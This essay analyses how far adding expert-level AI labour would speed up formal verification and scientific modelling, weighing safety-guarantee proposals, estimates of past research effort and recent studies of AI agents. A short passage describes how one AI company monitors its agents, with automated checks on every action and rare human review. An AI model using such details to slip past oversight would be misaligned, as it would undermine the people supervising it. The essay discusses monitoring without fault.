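# How far added expert-level AI labour would speed up scientific modelling and formal verification

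## The question and the argument behind it

Formal verification is the practice of proving, in machine-checked logic, that a program or design meets a precise statement of what it should do. Scientific modelling means describing some part of nature, such as a cell or the air around a wing, well enough to predict its behaviour. Both depend on specialists, who are few and whose work is slow. AI systems have begun to do some of this work. The question is how much faster these fields would move if AI multiplied the supply of expert-level labour a thousandfold or more. Expert-level means that the AI matches a competent human specialist at the task in hand; it need not surpass the best people.

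The speed-up from added expert-level AI labour probably differs between fields. Much depends on whether labour is the bottleneck, the input that limits progress however much of the others is added. Extra workers can start on proofs at once, because a proof is text that a computer can check. A biologist who wants to know how cells respond to a drug has to grow the cells, and adding biologists doesn't make them divide faster. Brain mapping needs microscope time before anyone can trace a neuron, and physics ranges from pencil-and-paper theory to experiments with particle accelerators.

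### What a proof covers

A specification is the precise statement that a proof shows to hold. For a routine that sorts a list of numbers, the output for every input list must be in order and must contain exactly the same numbers, each as many times as in the input. The second requirement is easy to forget, and without it a routine that always returns an empty list would pass.

Suppose the routine takes the numbers one at a time and inserts each into its place in a list that is already in order. The proof is by induction. An empty list is in order. If a list of *k* numbers is in order, inserting one more at the right place leaves *k* + 1 numbers in order, with none lost. The property therefore holds for lists of every length. A programmer writes this argument in a proof assistant, software such as Lean, Isabelle or Rocq (formerly Coq), which checks each step mechanically and rejects the proof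 if a step is missing. Testing could not cover every case, because even a list of ten 32-bit numbers can take 2³²⁰ different values.

Now take a drone that must not hit anyone. Its controller is also a program, and a proof about the program alone can establish, say, that it never runs two motors in opposite directions at once. But the code contains no people and no wind. To prove anything about collisions one needs a world model, a mathematical description of the part of reality that the guarantee is about. In a crude one, the drone flies at speed *v*, takes *τ* seconds to react and then brakes at a rate of at least *b*, while people walk no faster than *w*. In the worst case somebody walks straight towards the drone, and the gap that closes before it has stopped is

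$$d = v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2b} + w\left(\tau + \frac{v}{b}\right).$$

In this model, a controller that reacts whenever a person comes within *d* will stop the drone in time, and a proof assistant can certify this. With invented but plausible values (*v* = 10 metres per second, *τ* = 0.2 seconds, *b* = 5 metres per second squared, *w* = 2 metres per second), *d* is 16.4 metres. If a tailwind halves the braking, the drone needs 30.4 metres, so it can hit someone even though the proof is still correct.

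The specification is also harder to write. It has to define whether a person counts as hit if they walk into a hovering drone, or if they step out from behind a wall when the drone is already too close to stop. Somebody has to decide what the drone must do to keep the people around it safe and then express that mathematically, and skill at proving theorems doesn't settle that decision.

### Two proposals for proofs about the world

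In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Steve Omohundro, of Beneficial AI Research, argued for extending such guarantees far beyond software. They described a world in which DNA synthesis machines would need a proof of safety to operate, and drone control systems would need one before letting drones fly. They argued that advances in AI would soon make this technically feasible and increasingly routine.

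They are optimistic because a proof can be very hard to find but takes little computation to check. The number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with length, while a checker can be short. They point to one for Metamath, a formal system for mathematics, that takes up 300 lines of Python. An untrusted AI can therefore do the searching, while people need to understand only the checker and the specification. Breaking a proof into parts greatly shortens the search. If a search over proofs of length 2*n* takes 2²ⁿ steps, two separate searches of length *n* take 2ⁿ + 2ⁿ. For *n* = 20, that is about two million steps instead of a trillion.

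Tegmark and Omohundro split the job into four steps: discovering the algorithm, writing the specification, generating code to meet it, and proving that the code meets it. They wanted humans to keep control of the specification, with AI assistance. They thought the last two steps were the really hard ones, but they found the trend there encouraging. By their account, the share of Metamath's theorems that automated provers could prove rose from 56.5% in 2020 to 82.6% in 2022. They gave less attention to modelling physical things. They asserted that the behaviour of physical, digital and social systems "can be precisely modeled as formal systems", though they also listed a rigorous framework for hardware, with bounds on the approximation error, among the problems still to solve.

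*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a position paper that both men co-wrote with fifteen others, made modelling a separate component. It proposed to build guarantees from a world model, a safety specification and a verifier, which produces a checkable certificate that the AI system satisfies the specification relative to the model. Without a world model, the paper notes, one can verify only how inputs relate to outputs. That is enough for the sorting routine, but for the drone, people care about how inputs relate to *outcomes*.

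Dalrymple and colleagues say that the model need not be complete, and that the right level of detail depends on the specification and on where the system will work. They rank approaches by the safety each would give if it succeeded. A black-box simulator learned from data ranks near the bottom. Causal models that human experts have fully audited rank higher, and models formally proven to be sound abstractions of physical law rank higher still. They expect AI to help build the models, for example by having language models write probabilistic programs that describe the system in question.

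They also accept guarantees short of certainty. If the world model is wrong with probability at most *ε* at each step, then a policy proved safe for *n* steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − *ε*)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in a million per step, the guarantee over 100,000 steps is about 90%. They acknowledge in a footnote that even a perfect model of physical dynamics would not be enough. Whether a molecule is toxic, for example, depends on facts about human cells, which somebody has to infer from data and observation.

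### The fourth challenge

Dickson (2024) attacked both proposals in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, posted on the web forum LessWrong in August 2024. One of his reference points was the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory had used a formal tool to show that the lander's onboard computing was free of internal design errors, but they had proved nothing about the landing itself. According to one analysis he cites, computer and software faults make up about 20% of the failure risk of Mars missions, so even perfect verification of the code would not reduce the other 80%.

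He raises five challenges. The first is that proofs apply to symbol systems, not to the world. The second is that the AI threats that matter most, such as a new virus spreading among people or a chatbot feeding disinformation, are too complex to model physically. The third is that even with a model, nobody could measure the initial conditions it needs. The fourth is about help from AI. The fifth is about trust, since a buyer cannot easily tell whether a physical machine is the one the proof describes.

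The fourth responds to the objection that AI might produce the models and data if they are too hard for people to produce. Dickson partly agrees. He saw good evidence that better AI would help with theorem proving, but much less evidence that it could be disruptively helpful any time soon in the earlier stages, modelling and specification. The premises of the argument are as follows.

1. Human experts have put on the order of millions of hours, over several decades, into basic physics, biological modelling, brain scanning and proof systems. The results remain far from what formal guarantees about the physical world would require.
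2. An artificial general intelligence (AGI), on the rough consensus definition, has expert human-level ability at any task. At least initially, then, it is a computer version of a human expert and not something superhuman.
3. So adding several orders of magnitude more such experts (an order of magnitude is a factor of ten) need not bring disruptive improvements in modelling and specification in the near term.

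Dickson concludes that major AI support for verification against serious threats, if it comes at all, will come with artificial superintelligence, meaning AI beyond the human expert level.

In his third step he says only that disruptive gains are "not at all obvious", but his conclusion reads as a forecast, even though he offers it as a sensible baseline to assume. Getting from the first two steps to the third also requires an unstated assumption about how a field's progress depends on the number of people working in it. He lists proof systems among the fields that have absorbed so much effort, although proving is the one activity where he expects AI to help. He does not say how long "near-term" is, but five years is a fair reading.

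Dickson also objects on grounds of timing. He thinks poorly of any safety strategy that has to wait for AGI, because some of the threats, including disinformation, are already here or will be soon. In support, he quotes Tegmark and Omohundro, who wrote that an AI may need AGI-level intelligence to turn its own black-box knowledge into code, and that some researchers think it will be too late by then. But in their paper, they raised this worry only about the route in which an AI writes out what it knows. They did not raise it about their other route, in which a separate AI extracts the algorithms from a trained network, a field known as mechanistic interpretability.

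### The first replies

Omohundro replied in the comments under Dickson's post. He agreed about the fourth challenge, writing "Yes, this is our biggest challenge, I think," but he diagnosed it differently. He wrote that few people have experience with formal systems and that programmers have largely resisted them ever since Alan Turing published an early program proof in 1949, so humanity is far behind where it should be. He put his hope in AI theorem proving, in AI that writes programs together with their proofs, and in autoformalisation, the automatic translation of ordinary technical writing into formal statements. He reported that several experts expected AI to reach the level of a human PhD at theorem proving by 2026.

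Elsewhere in the thread he said that people can already do the modelling and proving he has in mind, but that the work is laborious and they usually attempt it only when the stakes are high. If he is right about that, labour is exactly what is missing. (He also denied that physics lacks a complete set of rules, at least for everyday conditions.)

Another commenter disputed the first premise's account of what is "required". Dickson had supposed that proving a DNA sequence harmless would mean simulating whole human bodies, cell by cell, for years. The commenter agreed that this would work but said nobody had proposed it. The proposals were for narrower checks, such as a synthesiser that provably cannot make certain listed pathogens. In Omohundro's still narrower version, a synthesiser would refuse any sequence that lacked a cryptographic signature from a governing body. People would decide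 which sequences to sign, so the proof would not need a model of the human body. It would cover only the mechanism that blocks unsigned sequences, including what happens when somebody tampers with it.

The thread also includes a working example of a narrow model, ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. Jean-Baptiste Jeannin, who works on verifying aerospace systems, published a formal verification of it in 2015. One participant read that paper and pointed out that the proof covers only a subset of the problem and assumes that the aircraft respond correctly to instructions and have no mechanical trouble. Many of the issues that the formal work uncovered had to be dealt with through simulation.

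A commenter who likes the idea of software that carries its own proofs thought narrow checks would soon reach their limits. One can prove that a program behaves as its author wants, even under attack. But to prove that it will never harm anything else, one would first have to write down every way the rest of the world can be harmed. The program might, for instance, set off an unknown bug in a database server across the internet through a series of innocent-looking requests. He expected the difficulty to be far greater in biology than in software.

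Dickson and one reader also disagreed about how strong a guarantee has to be. The reader objected that Dalrymple and colleagues ask for a bound on the probability of failure, not a failure rate of zero. Dickson replied that the distinction matters little for these threats, since a synthesiser that makes a bioweapon 1% of the time is no use to anybody. He also suspected that a guarantee with 50% confidence would take nearly as much modelling as one close to 100%, because either would need very detailed simulations of the AI system and its surroundings, and he invited others to sketch an alternative. Omohundro said that his and Tegmark's aims were much more mundane than their critics supposed, and needed no mathematics that today's graduate students could not do.

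## What past human effort says about the work that remains

Dickson estimated that people have spent "on the order of millions" of hours on each of these challenges over several decades. If that means one to ten million hours over thirty years, and a full-time year is about 2,000 hours, it equals 17 to 170 people working full time, fewer than in some university departments. Either these fields have had surprisingly little labour or his figure is too low, and which is true differs from field to field.

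### Counting the hours

Hardly anyone has counted how many people work in particular fields. Dragotakes and Casadevall (2023) looked for such figures for *Estimating the size of fields in biomedical sciences* and found little or nothing. The totals here combine published counts with guesswork, and only their order of magnitude deserves any trust.

Physics has the best data. *One million physicists* (Physics Today, 2015) defined a physicist as a member of a national physics society. It estimated that there were between 372,000 and 964,000 physicists worldwide, extending the membership rates of Japan and Ukraine to the rest of the world for the low figure and those of Germany and China for the high one.

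The total past effort also depends on how fast the workforce grew. Knödlseder (2026), in *Demographics and growth of the astronomy and astrophysics community*, counted the names on journal articles and found that the number of physics authors grew by 4.0% a year from 1975 to 2025. At that rate, the workforce was 1/1.04 of its present size one year ago, 1/1.04² two years ago, and so on. Adding up fifty such terms shows that physicists have done about 22 years' work at the present size of the workforce since 1975. Growth was faster from 1945 to 1975, at 11.3% a year, so the earlier workforce was tiny and the whole period from 1900 to 1975 adds little more than one year.

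For the high estimate, the number of physicists grows from 964,000 in 2015 to 1.4 million by 2025, and 23 years of work by 1.4 million people is 32 million person-years. But many of the society members in this count teach or work in industry. A lower estimate can start from the United States, where *Physicists in government by the numbers* (Physics Today, 2022) reported roughly 58,000 physics PhDs. American institutions host 23% of the astronomy authors in Knödlseder's data. If their share of physics is similar, the world has about 250,000 physics PhDs. If they spend half their time on research, that is the equivalent of 125,000 full-time researchers.

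For biological modelling, the only available measure of past effort is the number of papers. *Women are underrepresented in computational biology* (Bonham and Stefan, 2017) found 43,198 research papers from 1997 to 2014 under the heading "Computational Biology" in PubMed, a database of biomedical literature. *The continuing evolution of publishing in the biological sciences* (Kelly, 2018) found that the yearly number of biology papers grew by about 3.6% annually between 2000 and 2017. If computational biology output grew at the same rate, the total since 1997 would have reached about 87,000 papers by 2025.

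The work behind each paper is harder to estimate. In Knödlseder's data, each author produced 0.3 papers per year in astronomy and 0.4 in the earth sciences, or one paper for every 2.5 to 3.3 years of an author's time. Biology papers had 6.2 authors on average in 2017, and many of them probably contributed a few weeks, so one person-year seems a fair lower figure. The heading covers software for comparing genes as well as models of cells, and it misses much modelling work. Bonham and Stefan also counted 41,637 preprints in quantitative biology from 2003 to 2014, and only a fraction of those that later appeared in PubMed carry the heading.

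Brain mapping here means making connectomes, maps of the neurons in a piece of nervous tissue and the connections between them. There seems to be no headcount of the people who do this. The closest is Dragotakes and Casadevall's count of everyone who published on the roundworm *C. elegans* (7,903 names in 2022) or the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* (8,296), two animals that connectome researchers have favoured. Suppose that between 1% and 10% of these 16,000 people map nervous systems. If their number grew at 5.4% a year, Kelly's figure for biology authors, all the work done so far equals about 19 years of work by the present workforce, or about ten years if it grew at 10%.

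For formal verification, the developers of Lean reported in 2026 that more than 750 contributors had formalised over 270,000 theorems. If each theorem took one to ten hours, the total effort was 135 to 1,350 person-years, or between two months and two years per contributor. This excludes work in Isabelle and Rocq, which are much older than Lean, and the large amount of verification done by chipmakers. One commenter on Dickson's post wrote of "engineer-millennia" in processor design. Multiplying the Lean estimate by ten to include this other work is a guess. Effort is better recorded for single projects, such as the verification of the seL4 operating-system kernel or the proofreading of the fly brain, but these are small parts of their fields.

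| Field | Low estimate | High estimate | Person-years | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 125,000 people × 23 years | 1.4 million people × 23 years | 3–32 million | 6–64 billion |
| Biological modelling | 43,000 papers × 1 person-year | 87,000 papers × 3.3 person-years | 43,000–290,000 | 86–580 million |
| Brain mapping | 160 people × 10 years | 1,600 people × 19 years | 1,600–30,000 | 3–60 million |
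| Formal verification | 270,000 theorems × 1 hour × 10 | 270,000 theorems × 10 hours × 10 | 1,350–13,500 | 2.7–27 million |

"Millions of hours" is therefore about right for formal verification and brain mapping, though the high estimates are in the tens of millions. It is too low by one or two orders of magnitude for biological modelling, and by three or four for physics.

For physics, the correction seems to help Dickson's case, because people have put in billions of hours and still cannot model most of what he worries about. Formal verification has had very little work even on the high estimate, which fits Omohundro's view that few people have ever worked on formal systems. A thousandfold increase would bring the total to between one and fourteen million person-years, roughly what physics has already had.

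### What the totals leave out

The hours bear on Dickson's conclusion only if people spent them trying and failing to build models good enough for guarantees, and most were not spent that way. *Taking Census of Physics* (2019) describes how physicists split into narrow specialised communities as their subject grew, and a total for physics combines the hours of all these communities. Decades of work on neutron stars are almost no guide to how hard it is to model a drone in a gust of wind. Similarly, much of what Lean's contributors have formalised is pure mathematics, which they did for its own sake.

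The value of research hours also varies greatly. A modest amount of work at the right moment can matter more than millions of person-years at another. Knödlseder's growth rates imply that only about 0.4% of all the work in physics since 1900 was done before 1945, by which time physicists had both relativity and quantum mechanics. The true share is probably somewhat higher, since papers now list helpers whom earlier authors would have left out.

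Sometimes a project becomes practical when a new tool arrives. SampCert, a verified program for adding privacy-protecting noise to data, has over 12,000 lines of Lean. Its proofs use the Poisson summation formula, a theorem from Fourier analysis that was already in Lean's mathematical library, so nobody on the project had to formalise it. An hour of proving in 2026 therefore achieves more than an hour in 2013, when the Lean project began. Totals that count those hours equally make the field's progress look slower than it is.

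Finally, a count of hours leaves out the money and machines people had to work with. Knödlseder compared the growth in astronomers with the growth in their facilities. Over the past thirty years, ground-based facilities grew by 1% a year and space facilities by 3.2%. The number of authors grew by 4.3% a year, which multiplies it by about 3.5 over thirty years, while ground-based facilities grew by about a third. Each ground-based facility now serves about 2.6 times as many astronomers. If telescope time limits a piece of research, the extra hours astronomers have worked since the 1990s are poor evidence of how hard that research is.

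### Forecasting from failed effort

Suppose, though, that all the hours did go into one problem and it is still unsolved. Dickson inferred that several orders of magnitude more hours might not solve it either. Owen Cotton-Barratt's 2014 essay for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, offers a way to quantify that kind of inference. It covers one-off problems, such as economical fusion power or the Goldbach conjecture, where we don't know even the order of magnitude of the effort required.

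He gives each problem a difficulty *D*, the amount of effort needed to solve it, and assumes that spending less achieves nothing. Since we have no idea how large *D* is, he suggests treating each factor of ten within a plausible range as equally likely. A problem is then as likely to take between 100 and 1,000 person-years as between 1,000 and 10,000. He concedes that this is never exactly true but defends it as a simple approximation to what a very uncertain person believes.

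Let the plausible range run from *A* to *Z*. Before anyone starts, the chance that effort *y* is enough is the share of the range that *y* covers on a logarithmic scale, ln(*y*/*A*) / ln(*Z*/*A*). Now suppose that people have spent *x* and failed. That rules out every difficulty up to *x*, so we cut off that part of the range and rescale the rest. *A* drops out, and the chance of success by the time total effort reaches *y* is

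$$P(D \le y \mid D > x) = \frac{\ln(y/x)}{\ln(Z/x)}.$$

The chance is the number of orders of magnitude of effort added, divided by the number that remain. If total effort rises a thousandfold and the hardest plausible case would take a million times the effort so far, the chance is 3/6, or 50%. For the same case, a tenfold increase gives 17% and a doubling gives 5%.

The chance falls slowly as *Z* grows. For the same thousandfold increase, it is 75% if *Z* is ten thousand times past effort, 33% if it is a billion times, and 25% if it is a trillion times. It falls to 10% only when *Z* is 10³⁰ times past effort. For comparison, a million times the work done in physics so far would occupy everybody on Earth for 350 to 4,000 years.

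So a thousandfold increase in effort is far from negligible, even for someone who takes past failure seriously. Dickson's cautious claim that disruptive gains are "not at all obvious" is compatible with a 50% chance of them. His forecast that major help will come only with superintelligence, if at all, requires a much lower probability, which millions of hours of unsuccessful work alone don't justify.

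The "thousandfold increase" Dickson imagines is in the number of workers, while *x* and *y* are totals of work accumulated over time. Physicists have already done the equivalent of about 23 years' work at their present strength. A workforce a thousand times as large would do 5,000 such years' work in five years, raising the total about 218-fold rather than a thousandfold. If *Z* is a million times *x*, the chance of success within those five years is then 39%. Without the added workers, and with the usual 4% growth, physicists would raise the total by only 24% over the same period, and the chance would be 1.6%.

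### How far to trust the forecast

We often know more about a problem than that nobody has solved it yet. Cotton-Barratt gives the example of fusion, where another $100 today clearly won't produce a working reactor. Dickson's claim that existing models are *far* from what guarantees would require is the same kind of information. Suppose we are confident that a problem will take at least a hundred times the effort so far. The range then begins at 100*x*, and a thousandfold increase covers only one of the four remaining orders of magnitude, so the chance of success falls from 50% to 25%. If we are sure that even a thousandfold increase won't be enough, the chance is zero. A defender of Dickson's conclusion should therefore argue from the size of the remaining gap, since the hours already spent are a poor measure of it.

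If people already know a slow, repetitive way to do something, however, the labour that method requires is an upper limit on the difficulty, and *Z* may be only a few hundred times past effort. Omohundro makes this kind of claim when he says that people can already do the modelling he has in mind, but only laboriously. The claim is more believable for a synthesiser that blocks unsigned sequences than for a simulated human body.

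The formula assumes that the problem can be solved. When a reader raised this under the forum copy of the essay, Cotton-Barratt suggested multiplying the result by an estimate of the probability that a solution is possible. If we give a complete model of some biological threat a 60% chance of being possible, the 50% above becomes 30%.

The even spread on a logarithmic scale is an assumption, and other assumptions can give different answers. Cotton-Barratt also considered a Pareto distribution, which has no upper limit. Under it, the chance of success by the time effort has grown from *x* to *y* is 1 − (*x*/*y*)^α, where a higher α means problems of this kind tend to be easier. With α at 0.1, a thousandfold increase again gives 50%, and with α at 0.03 it gives 19%. He thought one might estimate α from problems people have solved.

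Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* estimates how long conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia stayed open. The data closely fit a constant rate of resolution, with half of the conjectures still open after 117 years. Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, could not reject a simpler model in which an open conjecture has a 1% chance of being resolved each year.

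The number of mathematicians grew a great deal over the same period, so a steady yearly rate has two possible explanations. One is that each proportional increase in total effort brings the same chance of success, as the Pareto model assumes. If mathematical effort grew by 4% a year, as physics did, the two studies imply an α of about 0.15 and 0.25 respectively, and a thousandfold increase in total effort would solve a typical open conjecture with a probability of roughly 65% or 80%. The other explanation is that the extra mathematicians made no difference, and conjectures were solved when someone happened to have the right idea. In that case, the chance of solving a typical conjecture in five more years would be 3% to 5%, however many workers we add.

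Hisano and Sornette warn that growth in the number of mathematicians essentially hides the true distribution, so the historical record can't settle this. Bergal adds that people may remember old conjectures mainly because they were solved. Thomas Bloom's website of open problems may provide better evidence. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that many of those who became active there in the autumn of 2025 were not exactly professional mathematicians. One of them, Wouter van Doorn, who works for a customer-support firm, took six months off in 2024 to do mathematics, partly because he saw how capable language models were becoming. If problems of a given difficulty begin to be solved faster as such people and their AI tools arrive, that would count against the second explanation.

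The forecast also treats success as a single event, which it rarely is in fields such as biological modelling. In a companion essay on whole fields, Cotton-Barratt assumed many separate problems, with difficulties that vary over several orders of magnitude and benefits that don't depend on difficulty. Each order of magnitude of difficulty then contains about as many problems as the last, but they take ten times as much effort to solve, so every doubling of total effort yields roughly the same benefit. A thousandfold increase in total effort is about ten doublings, which would take a field about 176 years by itself at 4% growth a year.

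He found roughly this pattern whether people choose their problems well or badly, though it can fail near the beginning or end of a field, and it fails if one discovery is worth far more than all the rest. Dickson leans towards seeing guarantees that way, since he finds even a low estimated failure rate much less interesting than a guarantee of no failures. People who would settle for narrower guarantees can expect some of them well before the hardest ones.

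The most important objection for AI labour concerns which approaches the effort goes into. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) models a person who thinks up approaches without knowing which are good and divides a fixed amount of effort among them. After a failure, this person can't tell whether the approach was bad or the problem is hard. If a thousand AI workers all pursue the approaches that human experts already favour, and those approaches are bad, the extra effort is wasted. But if AI workers are cheap enough to try ideas that nobody could previously afford to pursue, past failure is weaker evidence about whether they will succeed.

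Cotton-Barratt acknowledged that resources are not all alike, but he thought accounting for this would not change the expected results much. That is reasonable when a field's budget grows and pays for more of everything, but adding AI workers increases one input and may leave the others unchanged. Suppose a problem requires analysis and laboratory measurements in fixed proportion. If analysis grows a thousandfold while the total number of measurements only doubles, useful effort also doubles, and the chance of success is 5% instead of the 50% it would be if both had grown a thousandfold.

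## What an expert-level AI worker adds

Dickson's second premise is that an AGI is, at least initially, a computer version of a human expert. This is fair as a claim about the quality of its work. But he also treats a supply of such systems as extra headcount, and software differs from a new recruit in other ways. A company with enough computers can copy it, run it faster and keep it running all night, and a single copy may have expertise in several professions.

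### Four kinds of extra labour

More workers help when a job splits into parts that different people can do at the same time, such as correcting a computer's tracings of thousands of neurons or formalising theorems that don't depend on one another. The benefit shrinks when workers wait for one another or unknowingly repeat each other's work. Economists describe this loss with a parallelisation exponent *a*, where research output grows as labour to the power *a*.

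Faster workers matter when steps must follow one another. Suppose a project takes 1,000 days of work, and 100 of those days are steps that each depend on the one before. A team working at human speed needs at least 100 days, however large it is. One worker who thinks 30 times as fast could finish the whole project alone in about 33 days, and a large team of such workers could finish in a little over three days. Much of mathematics involves long chains of dependent steps, because a failed attempt at a proof often suggests the next one. Faster thinking helps little when the work has to wait for a physical process, such as the growth of a cell culture.

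Some problems need better workers, because solving them takes an idea that ordinary experts don't have. If the growing number of mathematicians really didn't speed up work on old conjectures, expert-level AI would make little difference to that work either.

The last kind of extra labour, a worker who is expert in several fields, is the hardest to compare with hiring. A team that wants to verify a drone controller may need a control engineer, a wind expert and a Lean expert, who will spend much of their time explaining things to one another. An AI that knew all three subjects would avoid that work. If Omohundro is right that few people have ever worked with formal systems, people who also know aerodynamics or microbiology must be very rare, and a system with both skills is worth more than one extra specialist in either.

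Copies of an AI system can also pool what they learn. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), based on interviews with five researchers from leading AI companies, raises the possibility that AI workers could review the entire research literature and spread ideas quickly through the research community. One interviewee thought that workers with the same weights, the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour, might avoid much of the miscommunication found in human companies. But they would probably also share blind spots, so agreement among a thousand copies is much weaker evidence than agreement among a thousand independent experts.

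### A fleet of 100,000 copies

Suppose that 100,000 expert-level copies work around the clock at human speed. Together they supply 2.4 million hours of work a day, or 1,200 person-years. Each copy works 8,760 hours a year, as much as 4.4 full-time people, so the copies match a workforce of 438,000. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, speaks of a "country of geniuses", but these copies are only competent specialists. They would complete Dickson's "millions of hours" in a day or a few days. The time they would need to match the earlier estimates of past effort varies more.

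| Field | Past effort, in hours | Time the fleet needs to match it | Fleet's work over five years, as a multiple of past effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 6–64 billion | 7–73 years | 0.07–0.7 |
| Biological modelling | 86–580 million | 36–240 days | 8–51 |
| Brain mapping | 3–60 million | 1–25 days | 73–1,460 |
| Formal verification | 2.7–27 million | 1–11 days | 160–1,600 |

This fleet comes close to the thousandfold increase that Dickson has in mind for formal verification. In physics, it would add less work in five years than people have already done. But the figures in the table are for workers at human speed. At 30 times that speed, the fleet would take between three months and two and a half years to match all past work in physics.

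Fleets of roughly this size already exist, if we count copies regardless of skill. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that in August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks on a computer) were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. That is about 720,000 agent-hours a day.

The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an experiment in which nine agents running Claude, Anthropic's model, worked a total of 800 hours for about $18,000, or $22.50 an hour. At that rate, a person-year of work costs $45,000, and the fleet of 100,000 costs $54 million a day, or about $20 billion a year. That is cheap for 438,000 experts but far more than anyone spends on formal verification. The price could also rise, since Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes a May 2026 estimate that demand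 for the output of AI models was growing much faster than the capacity to run them.

Also, 100,000 copies will not do 100,000 different things unless somebody divides up the work. If they all rank the possible approaches to a problem in the same order, they will all start with the same one. This is easy to prevent when the job is a list of theorems, but much harder when nobody knows what the promising approaches are.

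AI workers also need supervision. At Anthropic, an automated monitor checks every action before an agent takes it, and a second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, of which about 50 reach a human. Since 30,000 agents work five million hours a week, a person reviews about one case per 100,000 hours of work. That may be enough for the monitoring's purpose, which is to catch dangerous behaviour, but scientific results would need human review much more often.

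### Expert at a task, expert at a project

The fleet calculation also assumes that an hour from a copy is worth an hour from an expert. That is most plausible for short, well-defined tasks. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is the time a skilled human would need for tasks the model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put this at about three and a half hours for GPT-5, which OpenAI had released in August 2025. (A correction in March cut the values for recent models by up to 20%.) By May 2026, METR's tracker showed at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer, so this test cannot establish how much longer the newest models' horizons are.

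An agent that succeeds at 50% of sixteen-hour tasks, each two working days long, is far more useful on projects where its failures are caught. If a project consists of ten such tasks in a row and nobody notices when one goes wrong, it succeeds about once in a thousand tries. If a proof checker catches every failure, and a fresh attempt is as likely to succeed as the first, the agent needs about twenty task attempts in total to finish all ten.

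Anthropic publishes an index of how much of its own AI research and development Claude carries out. The scale runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where the AI finds a problem, solves it and deploys the solution without people. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while a human supervises. Mint reports that 26% of the work had reached AL4 in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, and that more than 90% had reached at least AL3, the level at which AI does large parts of a task under close direction. None was at AL5. Anthropic derived the figures from its own records, such as Slack messages, and used its own models to rate the work, so the rise since February is probably more informative than the exact percentages.

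How well agents do without that supervision depends a lot on whether a computer can score the result. In the $18,000 experiment, people and agents tried to train a strong model using only guidance from a weaker one, and were scored on the share of a performance gap that the training recovered. Two people recovered 23% in a week, while the nine agents recovered 97%. This shows that extra agent-hours can produce a much better result on a problem with a clear score. It doesn't show that one agent beats one researcher, because the agents had about ten times as many working hours.

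*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used problems without such a score. It took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to the machine-learning conference NeurIPS but were not yet public. One question was about the personas that language models can adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when new data no longer resemble the data that a model for tables was trained on. For each question, agents running Claude Opus 4.8 got six days, $3,000 of credit for running the model, separate credit for experiments, and web access. The two papers' authors then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

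The agents did all of the engineering. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired rented machines that kept crashing. This surprised the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed beforehand, since nine of the eleven had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not resolve. Kirgis and colleagues nevertheless rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

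The agents' first hypotheses resembled the authors', but the agents dropped them after small, weak tests. One agent planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked and concluded that no such signal would, which the reviewer called "a huge leap". AI reviewers pointed out many of the same faults the human experts later found, and the agents responded by adding caveats to their claims. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

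More copies of the AI might not have fixed any of this. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures, so switching to another company's model did not supply the missing judgement. Two questions are a very small sample, and the reviewers had already answered them in their own way and knew that an AI had written the papers. But the agents' own reviews did not recommend acceptance either.

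Both models are now some way behind the best. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026. By the company's own figures, reported in R&D World, it scored 52.6% on a test of scientific tasks for agents, against 24.7% for its predecessor and 22.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These scores don't show whether judgement about open-ended research has improved as quickly, because tests of this kind need tasks with checkable answers.

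### What reaches the end of the chain

An idea goes through many steps before it becomes a product that people use, and AI may speed up only some of them. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a package of code changes that colleagues normally review before it becomes part of the product. The company did not limit spending on AI tools, so He and colleagues regard its gains more as an upper bound than as an industry average.

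Active developers went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. To separate the effect of AI from everything else that changed, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI with the change, over the same months, among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. On a logarithmic scale, starting to use the tools added 0.11, and the experience that developers had accumulated by April 2026 brought the total to 0.38. That corresponds to

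$$e^{0.38} \approx 1.46,$$

their main estimate of the speed-up. Developers chose for themselves when to start and how much to use AI, so the exact size is uncertain. Two stricter methods found average gains of only 14% and 18%, though these probably understate an effect that grows with use. The gain was also much larger in code collections started since 2022 (44%) than in older ones (12%, which could be chance).

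Human review did not keep up with output. The company's pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose by half, so each reviewer had to handle twice as many. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. Automated reviewers took over much of the work. The rate at which developers had to undo changes did not rise, which is somewhat reassuring, but this measure misses many defects. Monthly spending on the main AI tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months, while output per developer rose about 1.7-fold.

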